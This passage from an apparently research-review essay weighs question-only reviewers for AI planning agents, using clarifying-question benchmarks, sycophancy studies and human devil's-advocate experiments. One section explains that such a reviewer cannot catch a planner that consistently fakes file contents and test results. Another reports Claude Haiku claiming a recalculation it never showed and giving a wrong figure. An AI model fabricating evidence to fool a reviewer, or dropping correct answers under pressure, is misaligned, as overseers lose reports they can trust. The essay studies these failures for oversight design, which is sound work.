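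Asking "any other constraints?" yields nothing, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. The simulated operator also rejects questions that cover more than three objects. Otherwise, one vague question would bring out every note, and the test would not show whether the planner knew what mattered. A real dispatcher would probably try to answer the vague question, but might not think of the early return without a prompt. The 19 people who played the operator followed the same rule and volunteered little, disclosing about 1.4 notes per reply. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

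The benchmark also calculates whether a fact is worth asking about. Let ℓ(x; θ) be the loss of plan x under conditions θ. The loss is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. If θ₀ describes the conditions without a hidden fact and θ₁ the conditions with it, the value of knowing the fact is

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)}

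Δ is the worst-case loss of the safest plan for a planner that doesn't know which conditions hold. If the same plan is best in both cases, Δ is 0 and the answer cannot improve the plan. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so Δ is 0. The true price of maltose does change the blend, and its Δ is 0.093. A fact's value also depends on what the planner already knows. Vehicle 1's early return is worth 0.353 to a planner that has only the records but 0.007 to one that knows all the other notes.

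When the four models tested had to ask for facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. No condition forbids asking, so the evidence on how much asking helped is indirect. The best comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, which asked the most questions, and GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost none.

| Tasks | Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all the facts |
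|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (8) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Easy (8) | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Medium (8) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.3 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Medium (8) | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Hard (8) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Hard (8) | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large (17) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Large (17) | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

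Both models plan almost perfectly on easy and medium tasks when they have all the facts, so most of the difference between them on those tasks probably comes from asking questions. By that estimate, questions recovered about 80% of the loss on easy tasks and 73% on medium ones.

On the large tasks they recovered very little. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the similar-looking facts that did not. These tasks involve many flights, ships or clients, and the operator sends at most 15 messages, so the planner cannot ask about everything. On 22 of the smaller tasks, a script that asked about every note in turn reached the best plan 21 times, so at least on those tasks, good questions could have brought out nearly everything.

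*From Questions to Decisions* let planners revise a rejected plan twice, which reduced average loss from 0.98 to 0.62 even for GLM-5.3 Flash, a model that hardly asked questions. But the operator who rejected the plans knew the day's true conditions. A questioner that hasn't seen the artifacts has much less basis for rejecting a plan.

### Asking about a concrete case

The operator in those tasks has the answers written down, but people often don't know what they would accept until they see an example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied requests that rule out plans the user would like. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily accept a 3.3 if meals cost less than $30.

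The researchers had an agent revise such requests with a simulated user before a separate planner searched for a trip. They compared four methods on 88 trips, using Gemini 3.6 Flash and the same limit on the user's feedback. The agent asked about preferences in the first method, and in the second it checked possible plans itself without consulting the user. In the third, it probed for exceptions by showing the user plans that broke the current rules, one at a time. In the fourth, it probed for trade-offs by guessing what the user might give up in exchange for something else and testing the guess with a pair of plans.

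| Request given to the planner | Acceptable plans it allowed | Allowed plans that were acceptable | Trips where the user accepted the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| After asking about preferences | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
| After checking plans alone | 22.9% | 6.9% | 19% |
| After probing for exceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| After probing for trade-offs | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% |
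| With a known good trade-off added | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |

The two middle columns give more weight to plans that the user strongly likes or dislikes. Probing for exceptions did best of the four methods. Probing for trade-offs works only if the agent guesses a trade-off that the user cares about, and only 28 of the 88 runs ended with a meaningful one. In those runs, 20.4% of the allowed plans were acceptable, compared with 15.1% after probing for exceptions.

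Both kinds of probing show the user plans, so this is not evidence for questions alone. Gemini also got its final plans accepted about as often, 31% to 36% of the time, when it was free to choose its own methods. But a questioner can describe a concrete case in words. In the database example, the company may only be able to guess at an answer to "How much downtime is acceptable?", but "Would you still do this on Saturday if customers couldn't order until Sunday noon?" gives it something definite to accept or reject.

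### Choosing the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only the ability to choose the right question. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model has to choose from a list the question that would supply it. The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time in school mathematics, but the best scores were only 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on block-stacking planning puzzles.

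Weak problem-solving did not explain the failures on the logic puzzles. When the researchers kept only the puzzles a model could solve once it had the missing fact, its score hardly changed. On the planning puzzles, the same filter raised the best model's score from 47% to 54%, so some of those failures did happen because the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and no newer scores on the original logic and planning puzzles seem to be public. The closest update is *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses harder problems that can lack up to four facts. Newer models, including GPT-5, reliably solve the simpler mathematics problems, but performance falls in every structured subject as more facts are missing. The models usually notice that something is missing but underestimate how much. On logic problems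 that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking too soon. When given the missing facts, they answered the logic problems correctly.

Huang and colleagues also found that models usually did better when they spread their questions over several rounds than when they asked the same number all at once. A wrong first question did little damage if the second was useful. Both results favour a discussion like the one in *Socrates* over a single list of questions.

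Training makes models ask more, including when they don't need to. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a training method that raised accuracy on QuestBench's mathematics problems from 32% to 54%. The model had to get the missing information and then solve the problem, not just pick a question from a list. On another test, two versions of the trained model asked questions about 38% and 50% of requests that were already clear, while an untrained Qwen model asked about none of them.

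Other models rarely ask questions, but the ones they ask are good. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous research tasks, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but its questions scored 94.7% and 89.5% on two measures of effectiveness. This is a decent argument for a separate questioner, because an agent whose only job is to ask doesn't have to notice that a question is needed.

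Results on the same benchmark also favour looking before asking. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, agents that searched and then asked succeeded at 93.4% of the ambiguous points, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed without asking. The agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked in easier cases. Even so, a questioner that cannot see the artifacts has no way to search them before asking.

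### What makes a question specific enough

El Baff, Opitz and Diallo (2025), in *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025*, entered a competition to write questions about arguments from political debates. The organisers called a question useful if it challenged the argument, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to challenge it, and invalid otherwise. The team had models choose the best questions by depth, relevance, reasoning and specificity. Four ways of choosing gave similar results. Having several agents write the questions helped more, raising the share of useful ones from 73% to 78% with the two larger models. The team's best entry scored only 55% on the competition's final test.

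For plans, the ride-scheduling task suggests a more exact standard. A question is specific enough if it names something the planner can check and at least one possible answer would change the plan. "Have you thought about data loss?" fails because the planner can truthfully say yes without checking anything. "Which machine holds the backup volume?" passes because the planner can look it up, and one possible answer rules out deleting the old server. A question about the operator's note that vehicle 2 must return earlier would name something specific but still fail, because the same schedule is best with or without that note, even though it sounds as important as the one about vehicle 1.

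A questioner often can't tell in advance whether an answer would change the plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, the researchers could calculate this because they knew all the hidden facts and had a solver. A questioner has to estimate it from experience with similar plans, which is another reason to give it notes on past failures.

### Faults that questions can and cannot reach

A questioner that sees only the plan can find contradictions in it, such as a step that restores data from a server an earlier step deleted. It can find missing steps if it knows what such plans usually contain. It can also uncover unstated assumptions by asking where a number came from, as the questioner in *Socrates* did with the threshold.

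Some of the faults in Sun and colleagues' benchmark are of this kind. In one set of tasks, they removed requirements from a project's documentation while the code still followed them. One removed requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse the ranking of the models under test. A questioner doesn't need to open the code to ask how the program scores unanswered questions, and the planner can look up the answer.

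The planted code changes are much harder to find by asking questions. Suppose a planner wants to compare two models using the altered scoring program, which is documented as requiring exact matches. The plan is consistent, the tests pass, and the planner honestly repeats the documentation. The questioner could ask the planner to score a paraphrased answer, which would reveal the change if the planner agreed to do it. But the questioner would have to think of testing that behaviour among all those documented, and nothing in the plan points to it.

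A reviewer that can only ask questions sometimes cannot detect a false report of what a file contains. It may expose a careless report, for example by asking for the exact line or drawing out two conflicting answers, but it won't expose a consistent one. A planner could claim that the program uses exact matching, quote a line that isn't there and invent a test result to support the claim. The questioner would receive the same text from a planner whose statements were all true, so someone other than the planner has to open the file to tell the two apart.

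## When a question makes the planner abandon a good answer

Questioning can also make an honest planner give up a plan that was right. Suppose the planner in the database example has already moved the backup to separate storage, and the questioner asks, "Are you sure that's the best place for it?" The planner takes the question as a sign that it made a mistake, apologises and moves the backup back to the old server. In the earlier formula for the net effect of questioning, d is the chance that questioning makes the planner abandon a sound plan.

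Researchers mostly study this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or give way to the other party regardless of the merits. A regressive change turns a right answer into a wrong one, and the share of right answers that a challenge changes this way corresponds to d. A progressive change does the reverse, and the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects corresponds roughly to a·r, the chance that a question bears on the fault and the planner repairs it. How often a model changes its answer overall doesn't show whether it is correcting mistakes or abandoning right answers.

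### The same claim as a question and as a statement

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly direct test of the rule that a questioner may not make statements. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They put each one to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in eleven forms. One was the question itself. The other ten turned it into a claim or the opposite claim, phrased as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction. The beliefs and convictions were attributed to either "I" or "the user". Two models graded every reply from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults.

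Replies to questions scored close to zero. Dubois and colleagues' estimates imply that replacing a question with a plain statement multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 16. Moving from a statement to a belief multiplied them by a further 2.4, and from a belief to a conviction by only 1.1. Most of the effect therefore came from replacing the question with a statement. The absolute size of the effect is less clear. They put the gap between questions and the other forms at 24 percentage points. On a 15-point scale that would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1 across all the replies.

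Having models turn a user's claim into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. This worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original claim.

This is encouraging for a questioner that may not make statements, but less so than it first appears. A neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree with, so a scale that counts agreement will almost always score the reply low. The questions in the experiment also had no right answers, and the models had not committed themselves to anything before the user spoke. The experiment is good evidence that a neutral question won't shift a planner towards the questioner's opinion, but it didn't test whether the planner will stand by a plan it has already made.

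The finding about certainty may not generalise either. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text, and found that plain statements produced the most sycophancy and statements phrased as convictions the least.

### Questions that carry an opinion

A question can also push the planner towards a particular answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested scripted objections on three small open-weight models. Adding a sentence that named a different answer to an objection that only doubted the model's answer raised the share of replies matching the named answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. The added sentence was a statement, but a leading question also names an answer and might have a similar effect.

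Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested tag questions, a milder form of leading question. The study covered 45 models in July 2026 and 106 by October. Each model gave yes-or-no answers about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The user either asked a neutral question or asserted one choice and added "right?" or "maybe?". Parikh tested both options in every decision so that any bias a model had toward one of them would cancel out.

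| Neutral form of the question | Agreed when neutral | Agreed after "right?" | Agreed after "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the first wording, adding "right?" made 8 models agree significantly more often and 35 significantly less often. The effect reversed as models got newer. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often. Every model family except DeepSeek's followed this pattern, five of the six, although most of the increases in older models were small enough to be chance. The reversal depends on the neutral question used for comparison. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, 81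 models agreed less often when "right?" was added, and none agreed significantly more often. There was no clear trend from older to newer models.

Newer models have not learned to resist leading questions in general. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. One model that agreed 28 points less often after "right?" agreed 48 points more often after this wording. A rule that checks only whether the questioner asked a question would miss the problem, because the opinion is in the sentence before the question. The questioner in *Socrates* similarly put a past result before its question.

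Making a suggestion more tentative doesn't seem to make it safer. Nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", though part of this may be because a model can say that either name might be better without contradicting itself. These decisions had no right answers, so Parikh measured agreement, not damage.

### "Are you sure?"

The question "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a right answer even though it names no alternative. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models this way on seven classification tasks. According to Gupta and colleagues, the models changed 46% of their answers on average. Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues blamed sycophancy on training that rewards the answers people prefer, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

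Training on people's preferences now looks like an incomplete explanation for why models abandon right answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. The challenges named a different answer and grew more forceful, up to citing sources. Models that had only learned to predict text gave up 59% to 78% of their right answers, while the finished models gave up 43% to 68%. So the tendency was there before preference training.

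Repeated challenges can reduce accuracy much more than a single one. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) used variants of "Are you sure?" to challenge an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions with ten options. Its accuracy was 32% after one challenge, 9% after three and 4% after seven, which is worse than guessing. Telling the model to be sceptical of the user, or not to agree just because the user said something, made almost no difference. Some newer models hold up better. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, a reasoning version of Grok 4.2 showed sycophantic reasoning in 37% of single-turn tests but only 11% of multi-turn tests.

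The best evidence on current models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). They challenged eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation in which the user only asked for the final answer again. Without this comparison, a researcher may blame the challenge for changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 moral judgements, "Are you sure?" changed at most about 3% of answers on average, while an opposing opinion changed 12% to 13%. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?".

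The effects are much larger than these averages on close calls. When a model's answers varied from one attempt to the next, "I don't think your answer is right" moved it about 37 points more than when its answers were consistent. Many decisions in a plan are also close calls, so these averages may overstate how stable a planner is.

On arithmetic problems with known answers, some models responded to a challenge by checking their work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when asked again without a challenge, and in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less reliable, but it did better when asked a question than when told an opposing opinion. After "Are you sure?", it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17.5 points, while a fairly confident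 opposing opinion had the reverse effect, by 16.5 points.

### One hundred plans

The rates in the earlier worked example were illustrative, but real rates have been measured for "Are you sure?". *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) reports regressive and progressive rates for four models from 2025, each of which answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions before being challenged. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones.

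Suppose a planner writes 100 plans, 70 of them sound, and responds to a round of questions at these rates. It spoils 0.541 × 70 = 37.9 sound plans and repairs 0.090 × 30 = 2.7 faulty ones. That leaves 34.8 sound plans, about half as many as before. The table gives the same calculation for all four models. The last column shows the share of sound plans above which the questions do more harm than good.

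| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Sound plans after questioning, starting from 70 | Questioning helps if the share of sound plans is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 75.9 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 69.5 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 67.1 | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 34.8 | 14% |

In the experiment, the challenge raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 73 to 79 because most of its first answers were wrong. If 70 out of 100 plans were sound, the same rates of correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones would lower the score. Gemini's gain is less certain than it looks because it depends on nine changed answers.

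Saadat and Nemzer also tried "You are wrong!" on the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its correct answers, compared with 9 after the question. But GPT-5.2 abandoned only 30, less than half as many as after the question. A ban on statements would therefore have protected Claude from the more harmful of the two challenges, but not GPT-5.2.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for a real planner, because "Are you sure?" is about the least informative question possible, the newest models change their answers less readily, and a planner with tools can check a fact before changing anything. No one seems to have measured the same two rates for specific questions about plans.

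### Reducing the harm

Developers could make the planner more stubborn, but it might then ignore good questions too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. Half of the claims were correct and contradicted an answer the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to be sycophantic reduced both kinds of change.

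In a related test, false claims from the user swayed the models about as much when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would. Shapira and colleagues argue that models give too much weight to whatever they read, and are not mainly trying to please someone. If so, a planner may also defer to a questioner that is another agent rather than a person.

Changing the questions looks more promising. The evidence for neutral wording is good but limited. Models agree less when a claim is phrased as a question and when nobody names an alternative or states a preference first. But "Are you sure?" meets all these conditions, and it still made GPT-5.2 abandon more than half of its right answers. It conveys only that someone may have doubts. "Which machine holds the backup volume?" should be safer, because the planner can answer it without reconsidering the plan, but none of these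 experiments tested questions like that.

No study has directly tested asking for evidence instead of reconsideration either. In the closest experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to arithmetic problems with their own text. When the text gave the right answer with every step, challenges made the model abandon it only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than asking again did. When the text gave only the result, the difference was 17 to 32 points. A planner that has its evidence written down may therefore be less likely to abandon a sound plan when challenged.

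A full derivation with a planted error also protected the wrong answer. It reduced the correcting effect of "Are you sure?" by 41 points compared with a bare wrong result. Text of the same length that only claimed someone had checked the work gave a third to three quarters of the protection that a correct derivation did, depending on the challenge. When the researchers repeated the test on new problems, they couldn't confirm that correct derivations protected Sonnet's right answers. Written evidence seems to make an answer more stable whether or not it is right, so the answer still needs checking.

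There is also no direct evidence on whether the planner should have to give a reason for every change. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tried two related methods on four small models that had just seen the answers of six simulated peers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer made them less likely to change it, even when they should have. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, propose a more exact standard: a model should change its position when the user supplies new evidence but not when the user merely insists. They use this standard to score conversations and have not tested it as a rule for planners.

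A required reason may also be easy to invent. In one of Huang and Zhang's conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly answered that a number would be smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds of a calculation. The user then said they were fairly confident it would be larger. Haiku said it would carefully recalculate every round, but it showed none of them and reported a result of 94. The true value was 87. The claimed recalculation is a reason for the change, so the reply would satisfy the rule. The missing work would have been much harder to hide if a questioner had asked for the value after each round.

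## Experiments with devil's advocates in planning and hiring groups

The experiments on models mostly challenged single answers, with objections that would fit any answer. Experiments that compare human groups with and without a devil's advocate are closer to a review of a plan, because the challenger responds to a particular proposal. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counts 52 studies of this and similar methods in the fifty years after the first one in 1969.

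Groups with an assigned challenger usually make better decisions. But in most of the experiments, the challenger could state objections and had read the same material as the planners. The results are therefore stronger evidence for challenging a plan than for challenging it only with questions.

### Critique, counterplan and consensus

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for groups of MBA students to decide what the company in a business case should do. In the consensus groups, members discussed the case until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half of the members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions, the other half criticised it, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept it. The dialectical inquiry groups also split in half, but the second half wrote a counterplan based on assumptions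 that contradicted those of the first plan. The two halves then debated which assumptions to keep.

In the database example, a devil's advocate might object that the plan never establishes where the backup is. A group using dialectical inquiry would assume that the backup will disappear with the old server and write a second plan on that basis.

Teachers and researchers of management then judged the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions. The devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups did better than the consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

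Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with more experienced people, middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies. The challenged groups again made better decisions, but their members accepted those decisions less. Members also reported rethinking their own assumptions more. This time there was no difference between the two kinds of challenge. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably.

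A group could also do well just by adopting its best member's ideas. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, checked this by comparing each group's work with what its members produced individually. Both kinds of challenged group made better recommendations than their best member did, while the consensus groups' recommendations were not significantly better than even their average member's. So the challenge did more than help groups recognise who was right. However, the devil's advocacy groups' assumptions were not significantly better than their best member's.

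These experiments have two limits as evidence about critics. A business case has no right answer, so a better decision means one the judges preferred. The challenged groups also split in two and wrote out their reasoning for the other half, which may help even if the criticism is poor. A fairer comparison would have the consensus groups split up and write out their assumptions too, then merge their plans without criticising them.

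The satisfaction results are still a reason not to choose a procedure by how much members like it, because the procedure they liked most produced the worst decisions.

### An expert's report as the baseline

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the usual baseline, with no clear difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. People in the baseline condition read an expert's report recommending one course of action and then made their own decision, so the experiments did not compare devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion. People in the devil's advocacy condition read the same report followed by a critique of it.

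The critique gives people more to think about, but it also gives them a reason to distrust the report. If the report is misleading, the critique can help just by reducing the report's influence. The comparison doesn't show that people with both a report and a critique decide better than people with neither.

Schwenk had tested this in 1984 by adding a control group that received no help. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people proposed strategies for a company described in a case. Those who read an expert's report and a critique of it came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read only the report, and the report had less effect on their final recommendations. A counterplan did not reduce the report's effect. But the control group thought of more alternatives for the company's functional areas, such as marketing or finance,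 than people who read the report and the critique, so on that measure the critique did not make up for any narrowing caused by the report.

For a planning agent, the closest thing to the expert's report is its own first draft. The planner in *Socrates* that planned to switch to XGBoost had chosen a remedy before it knew the cause of the problem, and a challenge can make a planner less committed to such a choice. But a question-only check should be compared with the same planner working without a questioner. The consensus groups of 1986 are closer to that baseline than a reader with an expert's report is.

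Later comparisons disagree about which kind of challenge is best. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups given a devil's advocate's critique considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups given a counterplan (dialectical inquiry) or only an expert's report. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry left those companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants who used it were also the most satisfied. Across the literature, Fjermestad finds that laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy, while studies inside organisations favour dialectical inquiry. Managers led the process in the organisations but not in the experiments, so the two sets of studies differ in more than their setting.

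In the laboratory, critiques did about as well as counterplans or better, which suggests that a challenger can be useful without offering an alternative. This gives some support to the rule in *Socrates* that the questioner may not propose solutions. The experiments don't support the ban on stating facts or objections, because a critique consists largely of both.

### Harsh criticism and quick agreement

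Valacich and Schwenk also tested whether the tone of a critique matters. In *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995), some participants read an objective critique of a recommended decision, and others read an emotional, carping one. Both critiques took the form of a consultant's report on paper. The participants then worked alone, in a face-to-face group, or in a group that communicated by computer.

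People who read the objective critique made better decisions. The face-to-face groups with the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives and made the worst decisions, yet they needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree. They may have united against an unpleasant critic and dismissed sound objections because of the tone. The critique was also a paper report, so no critic was present to notice that the group was ignoring it and press the point.

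Quick agreement is therefore a poor sign that a plan is sound. If the planner and questioner in a system with an approval gate settle most plans in a single round, a developer can't tell from that record whether the plans were good or the planner had learned to dismiss the questions. In Valacich and Schwenk's other experiment, groups that communicated by computer, which are more like two agents exchanging text, considered more solutions than face-to-face groups and took more voting rounds to agree.

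### Clues that only one member has

Some experiments avoid the need for judges by using a hidden profile, a task in which the right choice becomes clear only when the members pool what each of them alone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) describe a three-person group choosing between two options, with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B. Suppose all three members know the four facts for B and one fact for A, and each member also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each member then knows four facts for B and only three for A, so they all arrive preferring B, even though together they know all seven facts for A.

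Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows. A question-only check faces a similar problem, since the planner can find out things that the questioner can't see and has no reason to mention them until asked. In the database example, the key fact was in a configuration file that the planner had not thought to open.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested whether a devil's advocate helps groups make better decisions. Each group tried to solve a murder mystery devised by the psychologist Garold Stasser, with the clues divided among the members. According to Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, the control groups used Stasser's original instructions, while in the other groups one member was assigned to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. The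 groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than the control groups.

This role is closer to a questioner's than any other human role in these experiments. The instructions mostly told the advocate to ask questions, and the advocate had no counterplan to defend. But the advocate was also a group member with their own clues, and could state facts or name a suspect. Roberto adds that the researchers did not observe what the advocates did. The groups may have benefited from good questions, from the advocate's arguments, or just from having a member who was unwilling to agree too soon.

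The advocates also caused more affective conflict, meaning personal friction, and Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the method only for teams already used to constructive argument. They also expect it to help less when the hidden profile is stronger, as in the example above, where everyone starts out preferring the wrong option. Such groups are the ones that most need a devil's advocate. The method may help them less partly because the advocate lacks conviction, since sincere dissent tends to work better than assigned dissent.

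Roberto's other research suggests that devil's advocates do better when they get people to explore new options than when they only find flaws in existing ones. An agent that may only ask questions can do some of this, for example by asking what else the planner considered, but it can't suggest an option nobody has thought of.

### A language model that did not know the answer

The largest recent experiment used a language model as the devil's advocate. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers used text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings that the whole group could see and two that only that member could see. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

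| Candidate | Seen by everyone | Only member 1 | Only member 2 | Only member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Member 1 initially prefers A, member 2 prefers B and member 3 prefers C. This hidden profile is easier to solve than Stasser and Titus's because the members disagree from the start and one of them is right.

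A third of the groups had no help. In another third, a model sent messages to the whole group, and in the rest, each member had a private assistant. After each new message in the chat, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, to nudge a quiet member or to play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, a second call to GPT-5 wrote the message.

Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With either kind of help, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The model received only the ratings that members mentioned. So a helper that can't inspect the evidence or work out the answer can still improve a group's decision a great deal, which is encouraging for question-only checks.

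It is less clear that devil's advocacy caused the improvement. Summaries reached nearly every participant, while the devil's advocate messages reached 56% of those with private assistants and 76% of those with a shared one, yet these two conditions had identical success rates. The summaries may also explain much of the improvement. The example in the model's instructions lists how many exceptional ratings each candidate has, which is the count that determines the best candidate. Once the members had mentioned enough ratings, a summary in that form would have given them the answer.

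The model's help also seems to have made groups more willing to agree. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously for the same candidate, whether or not it was A. They also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. This is surprising for a devil's advocate, which is meant to delay agreement, but a good summary would naturally have this effect.

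The evidence on information sharing fits this explanation. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for A. Groups with a shared model mentioned 2.3, a significant increase. Groups with private assistants mentioned only 1.9 but chose correctly just as often. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private assistants may have helped people act on the information they already had. They also note that in earlier research, using a language model increased information sharing in groups without reliably improving their decisions.

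Even as devil's advocate, the model did more than ask questions. It was instructed to identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for choosing it, which is closer to a counterplan than to an inquiry. Since the model didn't know the correct answer, it would have argued for a worse candidate whenever the group already favoured A. The overall gain already accounts for any harm this did.

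The shared model's instructions listed the categories of information that each member alone could see, such as teaching or funding, but not the ratings. The model could therefore identify which subjects nobody had raised and who would know about them. A designer could give a questioner a similar advantage by listing the planner's files without showing their contents. In the database example, a file called backup-config would be an obvious thing to ask about. Nobody has tested how much of the gain came from the list of categories.

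A useful follow-up would compare summaries alone, nudges alone and devil's advocacy alone. It could also include an advocate that may only ask questions, and a fixed message telling members to list every exceptional rating they have. If the fixed message worked as well as an advocate, a reminder would be enough for this task.

### Challenges that people like

Language models may avoid some of the friction that human advocates cause. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would judge the junior's contribution and believed they could award extra pay for it. Each group discussed whom to promote or which business partner to choose, once on its own and once with GPT-4o presenting a counterargument after about every eight messages. The model used Socratic questioning,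 which leads people to examine their own reasoning, and was instructed to use an empathetic tone.

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. The juniors' ratings rose the most. They also felt slightly safer speaking up, with their average rating rising from 3.67 to 4.08, but the change was not significant and they still felt much less safe than the seniors.

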